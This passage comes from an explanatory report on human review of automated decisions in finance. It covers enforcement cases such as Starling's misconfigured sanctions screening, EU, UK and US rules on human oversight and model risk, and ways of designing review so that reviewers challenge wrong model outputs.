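Starling, a British app-based bank, began automated sanctions screening in 2017. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system was misconfigured from 20 July of that year. It compared individual customers only with sanctioned people who were British citizens or residents. These made up 39 of the 3,088 names on the British government's list, or about 1.3%.

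Starling's own control staff found the fault on 30 January 2023, when a review showed that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank corrected the configuration within two weeks and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, which generated about 48,000 alerts. It found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account during the period the FCA investigated.

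Those 48,000 alerts equal one for every 73 customers. At that rate, 10,000 new customers would generate about 137 alerts, and Starling was growing much faster than that. If the screening had worked, seven months without an alert would have been close to impossible. Anyone keeping a weekly count would have noticed. But the bank produced no regular figures on the number of sanctions alerts and had no record of ever testing the system. Testing it with the name of one sanctioned foreigner could have exposed the fault.

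People who failed to object in the FCA's credit card experiment at least had a wrong refusal in front of them, whereas Starling's analysts had an empty queue, which is easily mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. The analysts did not over-rely on the software, because no wrong output reached them.

The bank as a whole is harder to excuse. In March 2021 the FCA wrote to Starling that its policy was to screen customers against British, European, United Nations and American sanctions lists, but that in practice it checked them only against sanctioned people with links to the UK. The FCA had described the effect of the fault almost two years before the bank identified its cause. In February 2022, as sanctions on Russia expanded, the FCA reminded thousands of firms, including Starling, to screen against the latest list.

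Staff may have missed the error partly because the narrow screening looked deliberate. The FCA recorded that Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person whose move to Britain the authorities had missed, though the bank gave little justification. If staff thought somebody had chosen to screen only people with British links, they had no reason to look for a mistake in the settings. The FCA did not give this explanation, but it found that the bank's senior governance did not sufficiently understand how sanctions lists work.

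Starling also screened payments with a tool designed to screen customers, and did not screen some international payments at all. When it re-examined nearly four million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and reported multiple potential breaches to the authorities.

Another control failed because the people who built it did not know its purpose. In September 2021 Starling agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its defences against money laundering. An outside consultancy later found that nobody had told the engineers responsible for changing the bank's systems that the agreement existed. In July 2022 staff discovered that one control had not updated properly, which had allowed 294 people to open new accounts after Starling had removed them over concerns about financial crime. The bank fixed that fault within a day but did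 not tell the FCA until a month later. It opened 54,359 accounts in total in breach of the agreement.

The FCA fined Starling almost £29 million. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised.

### Not seeing, not acting and hiding

The same case could pass through several stages, and different people were at fault in each. Blaming all of these failures on people trusting computers too much would therefore be misleading.

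| Case | Error unnoticed | Warning or known problem left without an effective remedy | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | April 2007 to June 2009 | June to November 2009, while the firm delayed corrections | From June 2009, on a senior official's orders |
| JPMorgan | Spreadsheet errors, from early 2012 until the losses led to a review | Breaches of other risk limits, January to April 2012 | Not of the spreadsheet errors |
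| Wells Fargo | 2011 to late 2013, and the failed repair until March 2018 | The bank wrongly judged the error harmless in 2013 | No finding |
| Starling | Configuration fault, July 2017 to January 2023 | The FCA pointed out the narrow screening in March 2021 | No finding |

The Senate subcommittee accused JPMorgan of hiding trading losses and misinforming its supervisor, but the accusations were about the value of the positions and what the bank disclosed, not the division in the spreadsheet.

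None of these accounts describes someone discovering the error by reviewing an individual output. An AXA Rosenberg employee found the error by comparing two versions of a model. JPMorgan examined its model after the losses, and Starling's control staff reviewed the whole screening system. Wells Fargo eventually established that its own repair had failed. AXA Rosenberg's clients came closest to finding an error from outputs, but they were able to watch a portfolio for months.

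These cases also offer little evidence of the responsibility asymmetry in its pure form. The investigators did not describe anyone who accepted an output they believed was wrong in order to avoid blame for overriding it. JPMorgan's risk managers come closest, but their weak position in the office held them back. At AXA Rosenberg, employees stayed silent because a powerful man told them to. A bank could remove every penalty for overriding a model and still have both problems.

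Rationalisation is easier to find. People attributed problems to volatility or an over-cautious old model, called a fee error harmless, or said a risk had been accepted, and each explanation let work continue. These cases are better evidence than laboratory studies that institutions explain away a model's failures, although they concern poor results and warnings more than the reasons a reviewer writes in a customer's file. They also don't show whether people stopped looking because they believed the explanation or adopted the explanation because they wanted to stop looking.

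### What selection and hindsight do to the evidence

Regulators investigate errors that reviewers did not catch or correct, so these cases show ways in which review can fail but not how often it does. Suppose banks have 100 serious model faults in a year, reviewers catch 90 of them early, and regulators later publish orders about four of the other ten. The orders would not mention the 90 faults that reviewers caught. The settlements also record what a regulator and a firm could agree on, which may leave out the decisions of junior staff.

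Hindsight exaggerates some warning signs more than others. The complaints about industry exposure at AXA Rosenberg were probably weak evidence of a coding error when they were made. Suppose that 5% of quantitative investment managers have a serious coding error, and that in turbulent markets 80% of managers with an error receive such complaints, compared with 40% of those without one. A complaint then raises the probability of an error from 5% to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.38), or about 9.5%. That justifies a quick test, but volatility is still the more likely explanation, and an adviser could reasonably have believed it at the start of 2009.

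Starling's missing alerts need no such allowance, because a working system would almost never produce that pattern. The sudden fall in JPMorgan's VaR is an intermediate case, since a better model might also have given a lower figure. But a 50% fall was large enough to justify checking the arithmetic before anyone relied on the new figure.

A fault in a machine-learning model could be harder to trace than the faults in these four cases, where a person who looked in the right place could find a missing conversion, a wrong divisor, an inflated fee or a restricted list. A neural network that has learned to underrate some group of borrowers may contain no single line that someone can correct. Firms that use machine learning also still use ordinary code and spreadsheets, where the older kinds of mistake can still occur.

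Enforcement over machine learning in lending has begun. In the best-known recent example, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting. Her allegations included a failure to test its AI models for unfair effects on particular groups of applicants. As with Wells Fargo's fees, such an effect might not be visible in any single refusal. The case is only partly comparable, however, because this allegation concerned tests the company had not run rather than a reviewer who saw a wrong output and let it stand.

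## What law and supervisors require of human review

The complaint against Earnest concerned tests of a whole model, while other rules concern the person who handles a single case. Few texts deal properly with both. Data protection law protects the customer, so how it applies depends on whether a person really took part in the decision about her. Bank supervisors, who protect the soundness of the bank, focus on whether anyone can get a faulty model changed.

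| Rule | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU law since 2018 | Significant decisions that software makes alone |
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law, applying to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Human oversight of high-risk AI |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | UK law, in force on this point since February 2026 | Significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" |
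| PRA model risk principles | UK supervisory expectations since May 2024 | Banks' models as a whole |
| US model risk guidance | Not enforceable, revised in April 2026 | Banks' models as a whole |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary, final version October 2026 | Governance of AI, including human oversight |

### When a credit score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if a contract with the customer makes this necessary, another law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer reach a person, put their case and contest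 the decision.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU closed much of a gap in the rules on solely automated decisions. The rules had seemed not to apply when a credit bureau only calculated a score and a bank employee signed the refusal, because neither appeared to have made a solely automated decision. In this case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit bureau Schufa. The applicant asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

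The court held that the bureau makes an automated decision by producing the score if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, which only the bureau could give. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The ruling therefore makes it legally important how often reviewers reverse a model's refusals, though the court set no figure. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a lender's cut-off and its reviewers refuse 980 of them. Their signatures probably do little to keep the score outside Article 22. If they had granted 400 of the loans, it would be much harder to argue that the score had decided the outcome. Chen and colleagues' data on Chinese business loans do not include this reversal rate.

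Under this test, it makes no obvious difference why reviewers agree with the model. A lender whose reviewers accept low scores because the scores are reliable is in much the same position as one whose reviewers are afraid to override them.

A second ruling deals more directly with rationalisation. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Presumably "declining revenue" would not be enough either if the baker's trade and postcode had produced his score. But this right applies to automated decisions, so customers have a weaker claim to learn what drove their score if a human reviewer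 genuinely made the decision.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers further rights. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of the decision. These rights apply even if the processing wasn't the sole basis for the decision, so the lender can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on it.

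These rights depend on customers realising that something is wrong. In the FCA's credit card experiment, people easily spotted a false debt but often accepted refusals based on faulty logic. Wells Fargo's borrowers could not have known that a formula had inflated their legal fees. A right to contest is better suited to obvious errors and missing soft information than to systematic errors. It also doesn't help with loans that a model wrongly approved, because customers don't contest those.

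### A power to override, but no protection for using it

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud from this category. The category covers only assessments of natural persons, so it applies to the baker's loan if he borrows as a sole trader but probably not if his bakery is a company.

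Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and, in any given case, disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

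These requirements address some real failures, since a reviewer who can't change an output or doesn't know what it means is no use as a check. But the Act gives her the power to override an output without making it less risky for her to do so. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, a reviewer with full authority and a perfect understanding of the recommendation still refuses the baker at 7%. Neither article deals with how her employer treats her after an override, a problem the ACPR raised in 2020, four years before the Act became law.

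When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers set no such procedure for credit and left the form of review to developers and lenders.

The Act relies on other duties to address systematic errors, including testing, ensuring data quality and monitoring systems in use. These duties apply only to what the Act defines as AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. That definition would probably exclude the traffic-light systems in German banks.

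None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR and ordinary financial regulation govern credit scoring.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with more permissive rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a lender can rely on most legal grounds for processing personal data when it lets software alone refuse a loan, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it.

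These safeguards apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not say how much involvement is meaningful, but anyone judging it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance for the Act in 2026. In its earlier guidance on AI, it expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may treat the decisions as solely automated.

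That is a sensible way to catch rubber-stamping, but it could encourage two bad habits. The first is writing reasons mainly for the record. A reviewer who must be able to demonstrate her assessment will want to note a reason for each acceptance, and the easiest reason to write is one that fits the model's decision. The records would then look most thorough where reviewers rationalised most.

Reviewers may also override outputs for show. The reviewer in the earlier example checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and has good grounds for only 14 of her 63 doubts. Suppose her firm wants a 5% override rate to prove that its reviewers are paying attention, so she acts on 50 of those doubts, chosen at random. She corrects about 11 errors and creates about 39, raising the total from 20 to about 48. The ICO's test doesn't require this, since agreement with the model counts against a firm only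 if the firm can't demonstrate real assessment. But a firm can report an override rate more easily than the quality of its reviewers' thinking.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out five principles for model risk in its supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs badly. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA calls for validators to provide independent and effective challenge, and it encourages banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that matter to business decisions but don't count as models.

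Firms seem content with this. At three roundtables in late 2025, several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to a summary by the Bank of England (2026). But several thought their traditional validation methods, which focus on how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in their current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. Firms have an interest in lighter rules, but they were also admitting that a control they rely on is failing.

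Britain also makes named senior managers answerable for their areas of a firm. In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to lead a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. One subject of the Mills Review is whether these accountability rules still suit firms whose systems act with little human input.

### What American supervisors kept and dropped

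No general federal law in the United States gives loan applicants the right to a human decision. But lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and under the official commentary on the credit discrimination rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. This requirement applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and it is one of the few rules anywhere that directly covers the reviewer who writes "declining revenue" as the reason.

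From 2011 to 2026, the main text on models as a whole was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that made *effective challenge* a standard term in banking. In April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the term but changes several details that matter for human review.

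| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Challenge from a model's users | Useful, but may be weak and one-sided | Useful |
| Overrides of a model's output | Banks should track and analyse them | No passage on overrides |
| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | No explicit exclusion | Outside the definition of a model |
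| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Explicitly excluded |

In 2011 the agencies reasoned that people have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture support them. The 2026 text mentions misaligned incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest between departments. It still includes independence, which helps, but a validator can be entirely independent of the developers and still expect to suffer for delaying a profitable product.

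The 2011 guidance also noted that users' challenges "tend to be asymmetric", because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office provided an example less than a year later, when it wanted a lower risk figure and got one that had halved overnight. The agencies now write only that managers may raise questions, particularly when outcomes are unexpected, and that constructive engagement improves models. But at JPMorgan, the people best placed to notice that the halved figure was unexpected had wanted a lower one.

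The loss of the passage on overrides probably matters more. SR 11-7 treated an override as a sign that the model had limitations, and banks were supposed to consider rebuilding a model if overrides were frequent or consistently improved results. This was the supervisors' version of the argument for pooling reviewers' doubts. Banks may still pool doubts this way, and the new guidance encourages them to use feedback from users, but examiners can no longer cite an explicit instruction to count overrides.

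The new definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet calculations and rule-based software unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. A formula that overstates attorneys' fees, like the one at Wells Fargo, would probably not qualify. Nor would a wrongly set sanctions filter like Starling's, if an American bank had one. JPMorgan's risk measure would still count because it was a statistical model, even though it ran on spreadsheets. The agencies have a reason to keep the scope narrow, because treating every spreadsheet as a model would leave validators too little time for each one. Faults like those at Wells Fargo and Starling also fall under other controls, such as software testing, but those controls failed in both cases.

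The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to work out suitable controls from their general risk management. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks still have to address the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools they can use. Both may be right, but a reviewer checking a language model's summary of a customer's file has less official guidance than one checking a traditional credit score.

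### Ability, authority and incentive

The FSB's (2026) practices for the use of AI deal more fully with the reviewer's position than any other text, but they are not binding. The FSB published 12 draft practices in June and the final version in October, and did not intend them as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep them that way and not to let case studies turn into requirements.

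The FSB's June draft lists the belief "that human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. Its tenth practice defines meaningful oversight as people having enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The AI Act covers ability and authority but not incentive, which the responsibility asymmetry takes away.

The FSB suggests judging reviewers partly on the quality of their oversight decisions and rewarding good ones. It also wants firms to record overrides, look for patterns in them and use what they find to improve the model and the review, much as the American agencies recommended until April. For AI agents, it suggests investigating both people who approve everything unchanged and overrides that point to a pervasive problem with the agent. Of all these texts, the FSB's comes closest to treating too few and too many overrides as parts of the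 same problem.

Rewarding good review is hard because a bank sees whether a loan is repaid only if it grants the loan. It therefore has no obvious way to grade a reviewer's decision to accept a refusal. If the bank scores only the cases where it can see results, all the visible failures will count against reviewers who grant loans against the model's advice, and reviewers will again have a reason to accept the model's refusals. The draft does not address this problem.

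### Responsibility for the whole process

Some officials doubt that checking outputs one by one is the right control, at least for generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* attributes this view to executives at the Bank of England and the FSB, in remarks from May 2026. According to the article, they wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived. On this view, a bank that uses a language model to draft letters about missed payments should make someone responsible for the letters as a whole, whether or not anyone reads each one.

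Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said on 30 June that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to check all of an AI agent's actions was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She thought more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be needed. Her examples were trading and payments, where an agent may act faster than anyone can read.

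If a bank's software drafts 20,000 letters a day and a careful check of each takes two minutes, the bank needs about 83 people checking letters for eight hours a day. It will be tempted to employ 10, who would have about 14 seconds for each letter, less time than the first group of analysts spent on each payment alert in Baudel's example.

Making one person responsible for the process would help most with systematic errors, because that person could see totals that individual reviewers can't. It could also ease reviewers' fear of blame if the firm treated a bad outcome as a failure of the process. But the responsible executive also decides what happens to the reviewer and has a strong incentive to blame a subordinate who signed off. Seniority doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since a senior official ordered the concealment at AXA Rosenberg.

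The authorities still see a role for individual review. In its June draft, the FSB treats human approval of every decision as potentially suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. In the same month, members of a Bank of England advisory group were using a human in the loop as one of several features that could make generative AI easier to explain, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The officials' criticism is best read as a warning against relying on the reviewer alone.

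### Should the law insist on a reviewer?

The best argument for mandatory review is that the customer may have relevant information that the model lacks. The baker's explanation of the burst pipe can help him only if a reviewer can listen and change the result. The German applicant with the severance payment needed a human reviewer for the same reason. Validation, however good, can't replace this review, because a model that is right on average may still be wrong about a particular customer.

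A second argument is that somebody should be answerable for a decision that can leave a family without its home. People who feel that a decision is theirs may also notice more. In *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, Anderson (2026) describes a firm's culture as an unofficial warning system that works only if staff feel some ownership of the results. She argues that distance from AI decisions, opaque systems and scattered responsibilities weaken this feeling, so people are less likely to step in when something seems wrong. Her argument has some support from the microloan evaluators who worked more carefully after a message stressed their authority, but a legal duty could easily bring blame as well as authority.

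Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against such requirements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and neither explanations nor instructions to stay alert reliably fix this. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because having a human involved seems to address concerns about it, and that they let the organisations that chose or built the algorithm shift responsibility to the employee who operates it.

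The evidence from finance supports the second half of Green's argument, about responsibility, better than the first. Lenders' staff have improved on models in several field experiments, usually when they had information the model lacked. Green wrote about governments, where the person checking a risk score may have little information of her own. In Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiments, people held an employee *more* responsible for a shared mistake when her teammate was an AI. A bank that adds a reviewer to a bad model may therefore gain someone to blame while giving its customers very little protection. The reviewer may also do harm, since customers in Yang and colleagues' trial followed advice more readily when a banker stood behind it.

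Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before an algorithm went into use, the agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that people can oversee it as intended, and the public would then have a say. The nearest equivalent in finance would be a supervisor who asked for test results on the reviewers as well as on the model. None of the binding rules described here requires a bank to measure whether its reviewers catch errors, although the FSB's voluntary practices include assessing whether overseers are effective.

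Much of the disagreement is about what would replace mandatory review. Making someone sign every file may add little if the bank tests its model well, lets customers who complain reach a person quickly, and makes an executive answer for the results. But a bank that no longer has to pay for reviewers could keep the savings instead of spending them on these safeguards, and American supervisors have just loosened their expectations about testing. A right to speak to someone also helps more with one kind of error than the other. Even an imperfect right is valuable to the baker, because one phone call can settle his case, but the couple whose second income the software dropped may not know there is an error to report.

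## Designing review so that wrong outputs are challenged

The couple with the missing income need the bank to find the error for them, while the baker needs a reviewer who is free to act on what he tells her. A bank would have to change different parts of its process to help each of them, and few of the possible changes have been properly tested in finance.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence so far |
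|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal blame | Reasons for acceptances as well as overrides | Time, and a temptation to invent reasons | Some support outside finance |
| Unequal blame | Protection for good-faith overrides | May shelter careless or self-interested staff | Only proposed |
| Unequal blame | Rating reviewers on decision quality | Results are noisy and incomplete | One lender's records, with no control group |
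| Rationalisation | A judgment before seeing the output | Time, and more overrides of right outputs | Mixed results outside finance |
| Rationalisation | Explanations that reviewers can't edit | Text may be hard to read | Only proposed |
| Inattention | Planted test errors | Covers only errors the firm can imagine | In use at airports |
| Inattention | Lighter workloads and easier checks | More staff, or fewer reviews | Support outside finance |
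| Systematic error | A separate team with pooled data, audits and challenger models | Skilled staff and many hours | Support from investigated failures |

### Making an override no harder than an acceptance

Official advice often asks for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the model. *Human review*, part of the ICO's AI toolkit, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. TechDispatch (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, mentions that staff might have to explain why they rejected an output. Validators need those reasons, but writing them makes overriding an output more work than accepting it.

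In the version of McLaughlin and Spiess's theory with a fixed cost for every override, a cost of 0.5 lowered the reviewer's threshold for lending from 10% to 5%. Suppose the bank also asks her to give reasons when she accepts a refusal, which adds the same cost. Her expected cost is then 9*p* + 0.5 if she lends and (1 − *p*) + 0.5 if she refuses. The two 0.5s cancel, so her threshold returns to 10%.

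An officer who decides 19 applications a day would spend more than an hour and a half writing explanations if each took five minutes. The bank could instead pick a fifth of the files at random and ask for full reasons only on those. That would take her about 19 minutes a day and still treat both decisions alike, though the validators would have fewer explanations to read.

Asking for a reason for every acceptance may also encourage rationalisation. Asking what the reviewer checked and what she found is probably better. An answer such as "Phoned the applicant, burst pipe closed the shop for six weeks" is harder to make up than "declining revenue", and the bank also finds out if she checked nothing.

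Researchers class a request for reasons as a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that interrupts quick judgments and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which stricter forcing functions improved decisions but made systems less pleasant to use. The Chinese small-business lender already has its officers record reasons for their decisions, but it has no comparison group of officers who explain only overrides.

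Recording overrides can also discourage staff from making them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes an algorithm that sorted job seekers at Poland's public employment service. The handbook warned staff that the system recorded any change they made. Staff feared punishment for errors and rarely overrode the algorithm. The log may have been only part of the problem, because TechDispatch also describes heavy workloads, poor training and local managers who discouraged or banned overrides.

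### Protecting the reviewer who was reasonable and wrong

The Dutch Data Protection Authority says a firm should let reviewers go against the algorithm without punishing them for a mistake, while still assessing the quality of their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes that overriding the algorithm should not harm the careers of staff who have targets for how many cases they process.

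Reviewers will believe such a promise only if the bank says in advance what it covers. The bank might protect an override if the reviewer had no personal interest in the decision and recorded a specific fact that the model lacked before anyone knew the outcome. If the baker later defaulted, his loan would not count against the reviewer. This would reduce the part of the penalty that comes from managers, but it would do less for a reviewer who hates being wrong when the model was right.

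This protection could also cover bad overrides. A loan officer who favours applicants from her home province can still write a plausible note. The bank could limit this risk by checking a random sample of the recorded facts. No experiment appears to have tested such a protection. The nearest evidence is the microloan experiment in which a message about evaluators' authority made them more careful, but the message did not mention what would happen after a default.

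A second reader can share the blame and stop some bad overrides. In the earlier example, a reviewer who flagged 70% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones raised the number of errors in 1,000 outputs from 20 to 55. Suppose an equally skilled colleague also reads the 63 files she flagged, mixed with others so that he cannot tell which ones she flagged, and the bank overrides the model only if both object. If their mistakes are unrelated, they correct about ten errors and create two or three, leaving about 13. The colleague has to read the 63 flagged files and the others mixed in with them.

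This depends on the second reviewer being independent. TechDispatch distinguishes a sequential check, in which he sees the first decision, from a parallel one, in which he doesn't. A parallel check reduces the first reviewer's influence on him, although he still needs the notes from the phone call. Even then, two reviewers who both distrust florists because of one old default will make the same bad override. The rule also discards about four of the first reviewer's 14 good overrides.

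### Rating reviewers on their decisions

Chen and colleagues found that some useful kinds of soft information added more profit after the Chinese lender began to count defaults as well as loan volume in officers' evaluations. But this kind of evaluation covers only approved loans, so wrongly accepting a model's refusal doesn't lower an officer's quality score.

One year of results is also a poor guide to the quality of a reviewer's overrides. Suppose a reviewer overrides 50 refusals a year, and those loans have a true default risk of 7%, below the bank's cut-off of 10%. There is about a one-in-seven chance that six or more of them will default. A colleague who makes as many overrides at a 12% risk, and so loses the bank money, would average six defaults a year.

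A bank can instead judge a reviewer by how she reached her decision. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that holding people accountable for their process works better on easy tasks, while holding them accountable for outcomes works better on hard ones. Lending is a hard task with noisy outcomes, so a bank probably needs both. It could pool each reviewer's results over several years and have a panel re-read some of her files without seeing the model's recommendation. The panel should also read files where she accepted the model's refusal, since those will never produce a default. The panel's opinion is only another judgment, but it gives her some credit for challenging a bad refusal.

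### Asking for a judgment before showing the output

If a reviewer records her lending decision before she sees the model's score, her reasons for it can't be based on the score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation, in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced over-reliance compared with two simple kinds of explanation, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

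Cognitive forcing can also lead reviewers to override too many correct outputs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that it also made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right. Suppose it leads reviewers to reject an extra 15% of wrong outputs and an extra 3% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 30 more errors but reject 24 more correct outputs. If only 20 are wrong, they catch three more errors but reject about 29 more correct outputs.

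Later results are even less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent failure of human oversight. The researchers asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI, which the researchers described as 96% accurate, gave its opinion on each recording. It was right on nine of the first ten, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's opinion before classifying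 each recording. The others classified it first, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their answer.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Anyone who realised what was happening could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

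The physicians who judged first stayed about as accurate in their initial answers throughout, but they became less confident in those answers and gave up some right ones for wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. This fits a small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* of 206 cases in which 27 people disagreed with an AI. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale.

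The AI in the trial got worse unusually fast. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different sound, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes. Unlike these physicians, loan reviewers can sometimes phone the person they are assessing. The microloan evaluators who decided before seeing the algorithm's output went on to beat the algorithm, but the German bankers who did the same did not. Neither trial compared them with people who saw the output straight away.

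A reviewer's first judgment can be useful to the bank even if the reviewer later abandons it. In the earlier example of the missing incomes, reviewers had doubts about 15 of the 40 couples but acted on only three when they feared blame. A log of their first judgments would preserve all 15 doubts, and reviewers would need less courage to record them because they would not yet be contradicting the model. A full judgment without the model takes about as long as a manual decision, so a bank might ask for one on a random tenth of files.

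Showing reviewers the model's confidence may also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who could see an AI's confidence relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference. But a confidence score doesn't help reviewers catch errors the model can't detect. For example, software that has dropped a household's second income may still report high confidence in its assessment.

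### Keeping the model's reasons separate from the reviewer's

To prevent rationalisation, the ACPR recommends that reviewers not define or word the algorithm's explanation. Dupont and colleagues don't describe how to put this into practice. One way is to give the file two fields. Software fills in the first with the factors that moved the score, and the reviewer can't edit it. In the second, the reviewer explains her own decision.

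For the baker, the first field might read "trade and postcode" and the second might read "the fall in revenue had a temporary cause". A validator could then see that postcodes are driving refusals, even if the reviewer never mentions them. If the reviewer overrides the model, the customer also gets the reviewer's actual reason.

An automatic explanation can still be wrong or unreadable, and the FCA's credit card experiment suggests that showing people a model's rule can discourage them from questioning it. It may be best to reveal the explanation only after the reviewer has recorded her own view. Nobody seems to have tested whether separate fields for the explanation and the reviewer's reasons reduce rationalisation. A bank could test this fairly cheaply by comparing reviewers' written reasons with the factors in the score, with and without the locked explanation field.

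### Planting errors and making them easy to check

Airport security screeners almost never see a real weapon, so software inserts fictional ones into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. TechDispatch recommends this technique for people who oversee automated decisions, but does not report how much it improves detection.

The payment analyst who clears 1,800 alerts a day sees a real fraud about once every eight working days. If the bank plants nine invented frauds a day among her alerts, she sees one roughly every hour. After 20 days, the bank has 180 tests, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about seven percentage points. The bank should also plant harmless payments that look suspicious, because otherwise the easiest way for her to score well is to escalate everything.

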